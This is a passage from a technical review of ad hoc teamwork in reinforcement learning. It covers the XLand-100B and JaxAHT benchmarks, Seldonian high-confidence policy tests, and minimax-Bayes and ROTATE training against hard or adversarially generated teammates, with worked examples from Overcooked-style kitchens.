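Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) write in *XLand-100B* that data for in-context learning should contain thousands of different tasks. They say an agent needs about 2,000 tasks before it starts to adapt, even when each task is only to find two squares on a 9×9 grid. ICRL4AHT has over 100 million steps for each kitchen, but these steps use the same 80 teammates, and none of the reported experiments varied the number of teammates. More teammates might not be enough, however, because Nikulin and colleagues collected nearly 30,000 single-agent tasks and AD and DPT still struggled with new, complex ones.

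There is also evidence that sequence models can adapt to other agents when they train by playing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such models by reinforcement learning against a varied set of co-players. The models learned to find best responses during an episode, with no built-in assumptions about how the others learn. This result does not contradict ICRL4AHT, because the agents were self-interested and did not learn from logged data, but it suggests that the transformer itself is not the obstacle to adaptation.

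ICRL4AHT acknowledges that it used one game, two-player teams and a limited set of teammates whose policies never changed. It adds that the trained teammates may share weaknesses, and that real partners would probably overlap partly with those in the data. It suggests testing several degrees of difference between training and test partners. Varying how much of the data comes from each of the 80 training teammates would also be useful, because the benchmark currently tests what happens when a family is absent from training but not when it is rare.

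### A wider set of strangers

*JaxAHT* is a broader test. It includes scripted, trained and human-derived teammates in food-gathering and the original Overcooked, and scripted and trained teammates in Hanabi. Some of the trained test teammates come from the same methods that generate training partners, so training and test teammates differ less than in ICRL4AHT.

Its developers also checked whether the test teammates need different responses. They trained an approximate best response to each teammate, then paired every response with every teammate. Most responses worked better with the teammate they were trained for than with the others, though some worked well with several. This check is more relevant to ad hoc teamwork than counting how often two teammates choose different actions.

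Dividing by the best-response score also makes it easier to see when a high score came mostly from the teammate. If the best response to a utility-greedy cook earns 80 points, a score of 40 with that cook counts as 0.5. But the best-response scores are estimates and can be too low. Some agents trained with varied teammates scored higher than the estimated best response, probably because it is hard to learn by training only with a difficult teammate. The developers raised the estimates when this happened.

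The human-derived teammates in Overcooked are clones of the players in the 2019 study, so they may have the same narrow range of styles as earlier clones. For food-gathering, the developers used their recorded human games to train a skilled agent that stays close to human play. The program assigned bots to players at random, which prevents the kind of link between player and partner that misled Alice. However, players who often scored zero were later removed, which could bring back some of that link if certain bots were harder to play with.

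*JaxAHT* also contains a more encouraging result for agents that model their teammates. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA clearly outperformed an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with memory, regardless of which of two populations they had trained with. It had no such advantage in food-gathering and did markedly worse in a small version of Hanabi. The developers attribute the advantage in Overcooked to its division of labour, since the best response depends heavily on whether the partner handles onions or plates. Unlike AD and DPT, these agents learned by playing new games, so the comparison does not show whether MeLIBA could learn the same skill from logged data.

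Rankings also depend on which teammates are in the test. COLE, a method that trains an ego agent and its teammates together, was often the weakest overall but did best with teammates trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Because *JaxAHT* gives every test teammate equal weight, adding more of these teammates would raise COLE's average.

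## Accepting a policy only if the data support it

AD and DPT did worse than a random agent in the Test Wide kitchen, and a developer who knew this in advance would not have used them there. *Seldonian* algorithms make that decision part of learning. They return a policy only if a statistical test on the recorded data supports it, and otherwise return nothing.

### A tolerated probability of error

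Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named the framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of behaviour $g$ and a tolerated probability of error $\delta$. If higher values of $g$ are better, an algorithm $a$ that learns from a dataset $D$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

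The probability is over the datasets the developers could have collected, since any particular policy either meets the requirement or doesn't. With $\delta = 0.05$, if developers collected many datasets in the same way and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unacceptable policy. A run that returns no policy counts as a success, so an algorithm that never returned one would satisfy the constraint.

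Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with diabetes, using policies that set the insulin dose before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test to the expected harmfulness of a language model's responses.

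### From insulin to teammates

Zorzi and colleagues adapted the framework to ad hoc teamwork. Their motivating example is a warehouse robot that works among robots its owner cannot reprogram, some cautious and some reckless. The owner wants fast deliveries but also few collisions. The algorithm needs:

- a fixed log of games that includes every agent's actions and the ego policy used in each game;
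- a set of ready-made candidate policies $P_1, \dots, P_\ell$ for the ego agent;
- a list of possible teammate types, each a complete rule for choosing actions;
- one or more measures $g_j$ of desirable behaviour, each with its own $\delta_j$.

It then looks for the candidate with the highest expected return among those that pass:

$$\max_{P \in \{P_1, \dots, P_\ell\}} \mathbb{E}[r(H) \mid P] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_j(P) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

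Here $H$ is the history of a game, $r(H)$ is its return, and $g_j(P)$ is the average of measure $j$ when the ego agent follows $P$. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. In the first part, count how the game responded to each combination of actions. For each teammate, pick the listed type that makes its recorded actions most likely.
3. Use both results to predict how each candidate would score on each measure.
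4. Use the second part to correct these predictions and to calculate a lower bound on each score.
5. Discard every candidate with a bound below the requirement, and return the remaining one with the highest estimated return. If none remains, return "NO SOLUTION".

### Judging a policy by another policy's games

A candidate may never have played in the log, so the fourth step has to estimate its score from games played by older policies. *Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to games that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. By step $t$, a game recorded with policy $P_k$ has the weight

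$$w_t = \prod_{i \le t} \frac{P(a_i \mid s_i)}{P_k(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the ego agent's action in situation $s_i$. If the candidate would go to the plates with probability 0.8 and the older policy did so with probability 0.4, that step doubles the weight. The teammates' probabilities cancel out, provided that teammates act the same way in a given situation whatever policy the ego agent follows.

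These weights can get out of hand in long games. A ratio of just 1.1 at each of 200 steps would produce a weight of about 190 million, and a few such games would then dominate the average. Zorzi and colleagues therefore use a *doubly robust* estimator, which Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed for sequences of decisions. It starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. For a game with a single decision, the estimate is

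$$\hat\rho = \hat V + w\,(g - \hat Q)$$

where $\hat V$ is the predicted score of the candidate and $\hat Q$ is the predicted score of the recorded action.

Suppose a candidate always handles the plates, the older policy did so half the time, and the model predicts a 70% chance of success. A game in which the older policy handled the onions has a weight of 0, so ordinary importance sampling counts it as 0, while the doubly robust estimator counts it as 0.7. A plate-handling game has a weight of 2, and the doubly robust estimator counts it as 0.7 + 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.3 if it succeeded and 0.7 + 2 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.7 if it failed. If 70% of the plate-handling games succeed, both estimators average 0.7 over all games, but the doubly robust values vary less.

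The average is unbiased even when the model is wrong, as long as the log gives the older policies' true probabilities. Picking the wrong teammate type in the second step therefore only makes the estimates noisier.

### Subtracting a margin

The algorithm next subtracts a margin of error from the average estimate. Zorzi and colleagues tried two ways of calculating it. The stricter one is an *empirical Bernstein* bound, which caps large estimates. If every estimate has the same cap $\xi$, the bound simplifies to

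$$\bar Y - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} - \frac{7\,\xi \ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of games, and $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the capped estimates. With $\ell$ candidates, the algorithm uses $\delta/\ell$ in place of $\delta$, because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck.

The other bound, from *Student's t-test*, needs less data but assumes that the average estimate is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) considers Student's t unsuitable for importance-weighted data, partly because the variance must be estimated with the same unstable weights.

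The proof of the stricter bound also has a gap. The bound requires non-negative estimates, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant to each one and subtract it afterwards. Their proof that this constant is large enough assumes that weights never exceed 1, but a weight exceeds 1 whenever the candidate was more likely than the older policy to take the recorded actions. In their two larger games, they also restricted the estimates to a plausible range. Cutting off high estimates makes the test stricter, but cutting off low ones could make it too lenient.

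### Three games with a fixed teammate

Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three games. In Chain World, three agents advance along a line of ten states only when they all choose the same action from two options. In a two-player version of blackjack, both players must agree before either draws a card or sticks, but disagreeing earns a small reward. In the third game, two agents gather two food items.

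In the first two games, the measure $g$ was agreement between the players, and in the third it was the return. The researchers set each threshold by hand so that only some candidates were acceptable. They compared the algorithm with a baseline that skips the test and picks the candidate with the highest estimated return.

| | Chain World | Blackjack | Food-gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of situation and action | 20 | 8,192 | over 31,000 |
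| Games per dataset | 20 to 2,000 | 10 to 10,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Tolerated error | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Unacceptable policies, baseline | 10% to 25% of runs | often | none from 5,000 games |
| Unacceptable policies, Seldonian | none | rare, only with Student's t and very little data | none |
| Data needed to return policies | with Student's t, about 25% of runs at 20 games | 5,000 games | 5,000 games; about 75% of runs at 10,000 with Student's t |

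The baseline improved in food-gathering because the requirement there was a high return, which it already optimised for. The test is more useful when the return and the desired behaviour conflict, as in blackjack.

The low failure rates are encouraging but partly reflect how often the algorithm returned no policy. The food-gathering experiment also had only 30 runs per dataset size. An algorithm that failed 5% of the time would complete 30 runs without a failure about one time in five.

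A third method used the same test with a form of importance sampling that has no model of the game or teammates, and it almost never returned a policy. This shows that the model helps a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing the possible teammate types, because the model also includes how the game responds.

The algorithm's success also depended on how randomly the older policies acted. In blackjack and food-gathering, it rarely or never returned a policy when they acted at random less than 30% of the time. Logs from a polished agent that nearly always makes the same choice may therefore be of little use for approving a policy that chooses differently.

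For this report's question, the main weakness of the experiments is that each teammate kept one policy throughout data collection and evaluation. The algorithm had to identify which of the listed types its teammate was, but it was never tested with a mixture of types or a new type.

### Twenty games with plate cooks

Suppose a kitchen log mixes 380 games with onion cooks and 20 with plate cooks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the candidate itself played all of them, so every weight is 1. The developer requires a success rate of at least 70% with each type, with $\delta = 0.05$ for each test, and the candidate succeeded in 80% of its games with each type.

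The Bernstein margin is about 8 percentage points for onion cooks, which gives a lower bound of 72%. For plate cooks it is 70 points, which gives a bound of 10%. The candidate fails, and the developer gets no policy. Student's t gives a bound of 64% for plate cooks, so the candidate fails that test too. At the same success rate, the candidate would need about 260 games with plate cooks to pass the Bernstein test. If plate cooks stayed at 5% of the log, the log would need more than 5,000 games in total.

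This is a sensible response to limited data, but the published algorithm would not produce it. The algorithm tests the average over all the games, and for each teammate position it fits a single type to the whole first part of the log. If the candidate succeeded in 90% of games with onion cooks and 20% with plate cooks, its overall success rate would be 86.5%, with a lower bound of 80%, so it would pass easily. In a kitchen where half the cooks were plate cooks, it would succeed 55% of the time.

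Zorzi and colleagues' guarantee covers average behaviour with the teammate mix in the log. This is weaker than their stated goal of a policy that is reliable "irrespective of what the other agents are doing". Developers who want a guarantee for each teammate type have to label the teammates and test each type separately.

Separate bounds would also help if the mix of teammates changed. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) addressed a similar problem for classifiers, where the proportions of different groups among users may differ from those in the training data. Their method calculates its bound for the expected population instead. A developer can specify the future proportions exactly or as ranges (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). With the kitchen's separate bounds of 72% and 10%, a developer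 who expected between 5% and 20% plate cooks could rely on an overall success rate of only about 60%, with up to a 10% chance that one of the two bounds is wrong. A developer with no idea of the future mix would have to plan for the worst possible mix.

### Confident in the wrong policy

How well the test protects against confounding depends on what the log records. If Alice's log includes how likely she was to choose each policy for each cat, importance sampling gives the same corrected success rates as CTCAT (50% for policy 1 and 60% for policy 2).

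If the log records only that she used each policy half the time, the estimates are 60% for policy 1 and 50% for policy 2. Suppose she requires at least 55%, with $\delta = 0.05$ shared between the two policies. Student's t gives a lower bound of 56% for policy 1, so policy 1 passes the test and policy 2 fails, even though policy 2 is better. As before, more records of the same kind would not help.

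Zorzi and colleagues assume that the older policies are known, which is realistic for logs from an artificial agent whose developers kept its code. It is much less realistic for human games, because nobody knows how likely a person was to make each move. Developers could estimate those probabilities by behaviour cloning, but errors in the clone would bias the test.

### A type missing from the list, or from the log

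If a teammate in the log matches none of the listed types, the algorithm assigns it the closest type, which probably widens the margins but does not bias the estimates. Zorzi and colleagues therefore say that knowing the types reduces the amount of data needed but isn't essential.

A teammate missing from the log is a more serious problem. The guarantee assumes that teammates behave the same way in deployment as they did during data collection, so it does not cover a new teammate, even one whose type is on the list. It can also fail if a familiar teammate learns from the ego agent and changes its behavior.

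The method requires users to supply both candidate policies and teammate types, which Zorzi and colleagues acknowledge can be unrealistic. Calculating the model's predictions exactly also takes a lot of computation in large games, because it means averaging over the teammates' possible actions and every situation that could follow. The researchers tried replacing the exact calculation with neural networks and with XGBoost, another learning method, but neither worked.

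### When no policy passes

Returning no policy is a good safeguard when a safe fallback exists. In the diabetes example, a patient could keep the existing treatment. Thomas and colleagues warn that the framework may be unsuitable when a new decision must be made. A warehouse robot could stay parked, but a cook who stands still in a narrow kitchen may block the only route to the pot. The policy already in use is a natural alternative, though it may never have passed the test.

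Developers who get no policy will probably collect more games and try again, and each new test adds to the risk of error. If they run a test with $\delta = 0.05$ once a month, the chance of approving at least one unacceptable policy during the year could be as high as 60%. Dividing $\delta$ by the planned number of tests would keep that chance to at most 5%, but each test would then need more data, and it would be even harder to collect enough games with rare teammates.

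## Training for the hardest teammates instead of the commonest

Running a separate Seldonian test for each teammate type produces no policy when the log has too few games with rare teammates. Developers who need a policy anyway could train the agent for the teammates it performs worst with, instead of assuming that future teammates will appear in the same proportions as in the log.

Suppose that type A fills 90% of the data and type B the other 10%. The ego agent has two policies, which earn these returns:

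| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy a | 10 | 0 |
| Policy b | 4 | 6 |

Policy a earns an average of 9 over the data, and policy b earns 4.2. An ordinary learner therefore picks policy a, which earns nothing with type B.

An agent that cannot tell the types apart can protect itself by choosing a policy at random before each game. If it plays policy a with probability $p$, it earns $4 + 6p$ with type A and $6 - 6p$ with type B. Its *worst-case return* is the lower of the two, which is highest when they are equal, at $p = 1/6$. The agent then earns 5 with either type.

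The agent could instead limit its regret, which here means how much less it earns with each type than the best response to that type would. The best responses earn 10 with type A and 6 with type B, so the agent's regret is $6 - 6p$ with type A and $6p$ with type B. The larger regret is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where both are 3 and the agent earns 7 with type A and 3 with type B.

The two answers differ because the highest possible return with type B is only 6, which is lower than with the other type. When the agent mixes its policies evenly, its return is lower with type B, so playing policy b more often improves the worst-case return. But its regret is already the same with both types, and reducing it with one would increase it by the same amount with the other.

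If we add a type C that blocks the only route to the pot, every policy earns 0 with it. The worst-case return is then 0 for every policy, so it can no longer be used to choose between them. Regret with type C is also 0, so type C does not affect the worst-case regret. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prefer regret for this reason in their study of single agents that do not know which environment they are in. The drawback is that computing regret requires first finding the best response to every teammate.

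### Letting an adversary set the mix

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply the idea to teammates. They treat training as a game between the ego agent, which chooses a policy $\pi$, and an adversary, which chooses the teammate mix $\beta$. For worst-case return, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_m \beta(m)\, J(\pi, m)$$

where $\beta(m)$ is teammate $m$'s share of the training games. For worst-case regret, it is

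$$\min_\pi \max_\beta \sum_m \beta(m)\, \big[J(\mathrm{BR}(m), m) - J(\pi, m)\big]$$

The adversary's choice serves as the prior in Bayesian type inference, hence the name *minimax-Bayes*. A policy that solves the first problem earns at least the value of the game, which is 5 in the example, under any mix of the same teammates.

The adversary's worst mix in the example is half type A and half type B. Training on a fixed 50:50 mix would not be enough, however, because every policy averages 5 there, including policy a. Balancing a dataset is therefore different from making an agent robust, and the method has to adjust the mix and the policy together:

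1. Start with a random policy and an even mix.
2. Estimate the policy's return, or its regret, with each teammate.
3. Shift the mix towards teammates with low returns, or towards those with high regret.
4. Improve the policy a little for the new mix.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the worst-case-return version, step 3 subtracts a small multiple of each teammate's return from its share, then adjusts the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent plays policy a, the mix is even and the multiplier is 0.01. The shares fall to 40% for type A and 50% for type B, and adding 5 points to each brings the total back to 100%. With the new shares of 45% and 55%, policy b earns 5.1 on average and policy a earns 4.5, so step 4 moves the agent towards policy b. If the agent moves too far towards policy b, type A becomes the harder partner and the mix shifts back towards type A.

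This procedure does not depend on how often each teammate type appears in the log. It would work the same way if type A made up 99% of the data instead of 90%, provided that the developer could still play games with both types.

### Ten partners in a kitchen

Villin and colleagues tested the method in two kitchens from a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The game comes from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. The researchers trained ten teammates that differed in how much weight they gave their partner's reward and how strongly they avoided losses. They trained another ten the same way for testing.

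They compared the two minimax versions with self-play, fictitious play and best-response learning. In fictitious play, the agent trains with its own earlier versions. Best-response learning draws all the training scenarios equally often. Every agent trained for 40 million time steps. The table shows the results with the ten test teammates and with Melting Pot's own partners, averaged over three training runs.

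| | Test teammates: average return | Lowest return | Highest regret | Melting Pot partners: average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 196 | 66 | 266 | 274 | 225 | 118 |
| Worst-case regret | 172 | 65 | 248 | 207 | 149 | 187 |
| Best-response learning | 151 | 34 | 327 | 172 | 106 | 228 |
| Fictitious play | 152 | 17 | 370 | 122 | 41 | 295 |
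| Self-play | 117 | 7 | 368 | 101 | 29 | 293 |

With its least compatible test teammate, the agent trained for worst-case return earned about twice as much as the best-response learner. Its average return was also higher, so robustness did not seem to reduce average return.

The results with the training teammates suggest a less favourable explanation, which is that the best-response learner had not finished learning. It averaged 210 and the worst-case-return agent averaged 267, although best-response learning tries to maximise exactly this equal-weight average. A fully trained best-response learner would have averaged at least as much as the other agent. In one kitchen, the best-response learner still scored close to zero in at least one training scenario. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix works like a curriculum and helps the agent to learn faster. That is useful, but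 it doesn't show how much average score would be given up for robustness if both agents had learned all they could.

Oddly, training for worst-case return gave lower regret with Melting Pot's partners than training to minimize regret did. This may be because the regret version relied on poor estimates of the best responses.

Coverage remains a problem. The worst-case-return agent never averaged below 225 with a training teammate, but fell to 66 with the hardest test teammate. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for strangers who behave almost like a known teammate. If the action probabilities differ by less than $\epsilon$ in total, the worst-case return falls by at most

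$$\frac{\epsilon\, T^2 \rho_{\max}}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The bound is very loose. In another of their experiments, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, three rounds and a largest reward of 5, it allows a fall of 11.25 points from a worst-case return of 3. Since no return in that game can be negative, the guarantee is empty even there, and it weakens with the square of the game's length.

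### Creating teammates that expose a weakness

The minimax-Bayes method can only choose among teammates that someone has already built. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, also create the teammates. Their system alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the ego agent. Train a new teammate, together with a partner that learns to be its best response, so that the ego agent's regret with this teammate is as high as possible.
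2. Add the teammate to a stored population, then train the ego agent with teammates drawn evenly from the whole population.

Keeping a stored population of old teammates stops the agent from forgetting how to play with them. Without this population, scores fell in five of the six tasks.

A teammate that causes high regret is not necessarily useful. In a small example from the paper, a teammate can choose X, which earns the team 5 points whatever the ego agent does, or Y, which earns 1 or 0 depending on the ego agent's action. Regret is always zero with X and can be positive with Y, so a teammate that maximises regret chooses Y, and the team earns at most 1 point instead of 5.

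Wang and colleagues first counter this by adding $\lambda$ times the teammate's return with its best response to the quantity it maximises. They prove that this return is then at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1} R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda + 1} R_{\min}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return any teammate can reach with its best response and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return any teammate can reach with the current ego agent. If these are 100 and 0, $\lambda = 1$ guarantees 50 points and $\lambda = 4$ guarantees 80.

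A teammate can meet this requirement and still sabotage the ego agent. For example, a robot cook might work well but stop for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The best response to this cook is to keep away from it, which earns the pair a high score. An ego agent that comes too close once earns nothing after that, so its regret is high but it learns very little.

ROTATE therefore also checks what the teammate can achieve from situations that arise with the ego agent. It lets the two play up to some point, then replaces the ego agent with the teammate's own partner and measures what the pair can still earn. The teammate maximises

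$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{regret from } s\big] + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{ego}}\big[V(s)\big] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{BR}}\big[V(s)\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the teammate and its best response can still earn from situation $s$. The $\lambda_1$ term uses situations from games with the ego agent, the $\lambda_2$ term uses those from games with the best response, and the regret term uses both equally. A robot that had stopped permanently would have a $V(s)$ of zero, so stopping would now lower its score.

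The safeguard worked in a small matching game in which either player could end play, with a penalty for both. Teammates trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never ended it. The safeguard mattered less in the six larger tasks, because the simpler requirement on whole games already closed part of the gap to ROTATE in four of them.

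### Foraging and five kitchens

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE in food-gathering and in the five original Overcooked kitchens. Each task had 9 to 13 test teammates, some scripted and some trained by two other methods. The table compares ROTATE with CoMeDi, the strongest competing method overall, and with Minimax Return, which creates teammates that make the team's return as low as possible. Average return is the percentage of food collected in food-gathering and the number of points in Overcooked. Lowest return is the agent's return with its worst partner, as a fraction of the estimated best-response return with that partner.

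| | ROTATE: average | Lowest | CoMeDi: average | Lowest | Minimax Return: average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-gathering | 89.5 | 0.79 | 85.8 | 0.78 | 19.0 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 175 | 0.34 | 145 | 0.27 | 108 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 252 | 0.56 | 168 | 0.37 | 259 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83 | 0.39 | 72 | 0.24 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 0.42 | 112 | 0.28 | 78 | 0.26 |
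| Forced Coordination | 107 | 0.47 | 104 | 0.42 | 36 | 0.16 |

ROTATE had the highest average and worst-case scores of the seven methods in five tasks. Its lead over CoMeDi was small in three of them, and its worst-case score in Cramped Room was still low, at 0.34.

Minimax Return did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. An unhelpful partner can do only limited harm there, and practising with one teaches the agent to be self-sufficient. Minimax Return did worst in food-gathering and Forced Coordination, where no agent can score alone.

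That failure seems to conflict with the Melting Pot results, where training for worst-case return did best. It probably worked there because Villin and colleagues' adversary had to choose from ten reasonably cooperative teammates, and with each of them some policies earned more than others. A generator has no such restriction and can create the equivalent of type C. Worst-case return is therefore a reasonable target when training with a fixed pool of workable teammates, but a poor objective for generating new ones.

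Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE with clones of the players from the 2019 Overcooked study, but not with people. It had the highest average in two kitchens and was close to the best in the other three. Its lowest score was 0.61, where 1 is the score of a clone playing with itself. Every other method scored below 0.6 in at least one kitchen.

### What robustness costs

The obvious objection is that preparing for the worst sacrifices performance with the teammates the agent will usually meet. In the example, the cost depends on the mix at deployment:

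| Share of type A at deployment | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy a | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Best worst-case return | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best worst-case regret | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

If new teammates come in the same mix as in the log, guarding against low returns lowers the score by 4 points per game, and guarding against regret lowers it by 2.4. These are large losses for protection against a change in the mix that may never happen.

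Villin and colleagues measured the trade-off between average and worst-case scores most cleanly in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game small enough to calculate exactly. Each player earns 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The training partners followed nine simple strategies. With these partners, best-response learning averaged 8.54 points, training to minimize regret averaged 8.23, and training to maximize worst-case return averaged 7.69. Their lowest scores were 2.00, 2.26 and 3.00, respectively.

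The agent trained for worst-case return gained its one-point advantage by defecting nearly all the time. Its training had concentrated on a partner who always defects, so it never learned how to respond to one who cooperates. Two copies of this agent earn 3 points each, although mutual cooperation would earn them 12. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a pure teamwork problem, but the same thing could happen in a kitchen if the adversary concentrated training on cooks who never help.

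*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026), which studies games between opposing teams, makes a similar objection to both kinds of worst case. Worst-case methods ignore how likely each type is, so one very difficult but rare type can determine the whole policy. The paper's remedy uses rough knowledge of the mix. Any type or combination of types that was rare must remain rare, while the rest of the probability can move freely among the common types. With shares of 35%, 35%, 15%, 12% and 3% and a limit of 12%, the adversary could put all the probability on the 15% type but no more than 12% on either of the last two.

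This compromise works only if the types that are rare in the log are also rare among the teammates the agent will meet. In the two-type example, any limit below 50% on type B leads back to policy a, because the gain with type A then outweighs the loss with type B. If type B made up 10% of the log only because its players were hard to recruit, the limit would carry that recruitment bias into the agent's policy.

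The trade-off also shrinks when the agent can recognise its partner, which was impossible in the example. An agent has to give up average performance for robustness only when it has no way left to improve both, and better training partners can improve both. In *PopGen* (2026), larger and more diverse training populations raised both average and worst-case returns with unseen partners, though the average improved little beyond four teammates.

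ROTATE only partly trains for the worst case. Its generator searches for the ego agent's weaknesses, but the ego agent practises equally often with every stored teammate. Wang and colleagues avoided concentrating on the hardest teammates because some regret cannot be removed. For example, if two agents must each grab a different object at the same moment, no policy can suit both a partner who always takes the first object and one who always takes the second. An agent that trained mainly with such partners would stop learning anything useful.

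### Without a simulator

Both methods require new games. The minimax-Bayes method repeatedly pairs the policy with every known teammate as the policy changes, and ROTATE trains new teammates from scratch. A developer with only a log can do neither, although the adversarial weighting might also work on logged data.

Robotics researchers already use such weighting on fixed data. *Re-Mix* (2024) divides robot demonstrations into groups and gives more weight to the groups that the model imitates badly. Some groups are inherently harder to imitate, as unscrewing a bottle cap is harder than picking up an object, and weighting by raw error would overemphasize them. *Re-Mix* therefore subtracts the error of a reference model, much as regret excludes losses that no policy could avoid. *ProMix* (2026) found that this subtraction prevents the weights from collapsing onto the hardest groups.

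In ad hoc teamwork, the groups could be teammate types. But these methods measure how well a model copies the recorded actions, not how well the team did. If the ego agent played badly with plate cooks in the logged games, giving those games extra weight would teach the model to copy the bad play more closely.

To use returns instead, the developer would have to estimate each policy's return with each type from the log, and the estimates for rare types would be noisy. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time with each of ten types, and the log has 20 games with each. The lowest of the ten estimated success rates would typically be about 65%, so the adversary would give extra weight to a type whose estimate was low only by chance.

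Regret is even harder to estimate because it depends on a best response that may not be in the log. If the recorded agent had only ever used policy a with type B, the best recorded return with type B would be 0. The estimated regret would then also be 0, although the real regret is 6, and the method would ignore the type for which improvement was most needed. Worst-case return would still identify type B as a problem, but the log would not show which policy works better with it.

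Worst-case training could also avoid confounding if every instance had a label. Both of Alice's policies did worst with kittens, so she would choose policy 2 if she compared them on their worst age group. If her log recorded only "cat", the adversary would have just one group to weight, and Alice would still choose policy 1.

Another approach is to train for the worst case among possible changes in how the environment, including teammates, responds to the agent. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) does this by reweighting recorded demonstrations, without needing a simulator. The method has worked in simulated control tasks, but it protects only against limited departures from the recorded conditions, and a teammate with an entirely different role would probably be a larger departure.

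A fixed log has no equivalent of ROTATE's generator. Developers who have the game's software but only recorded teammates could clone the recorded players and let an adversary choose among the clones, or search a generative model for high-regret teammates, as GOAT does. Without the software, they would also have to learn a model of the game from the log. The generator would then probably exploit the model's mistakes, because regret appears high wherever the model overestimates the best response's score.
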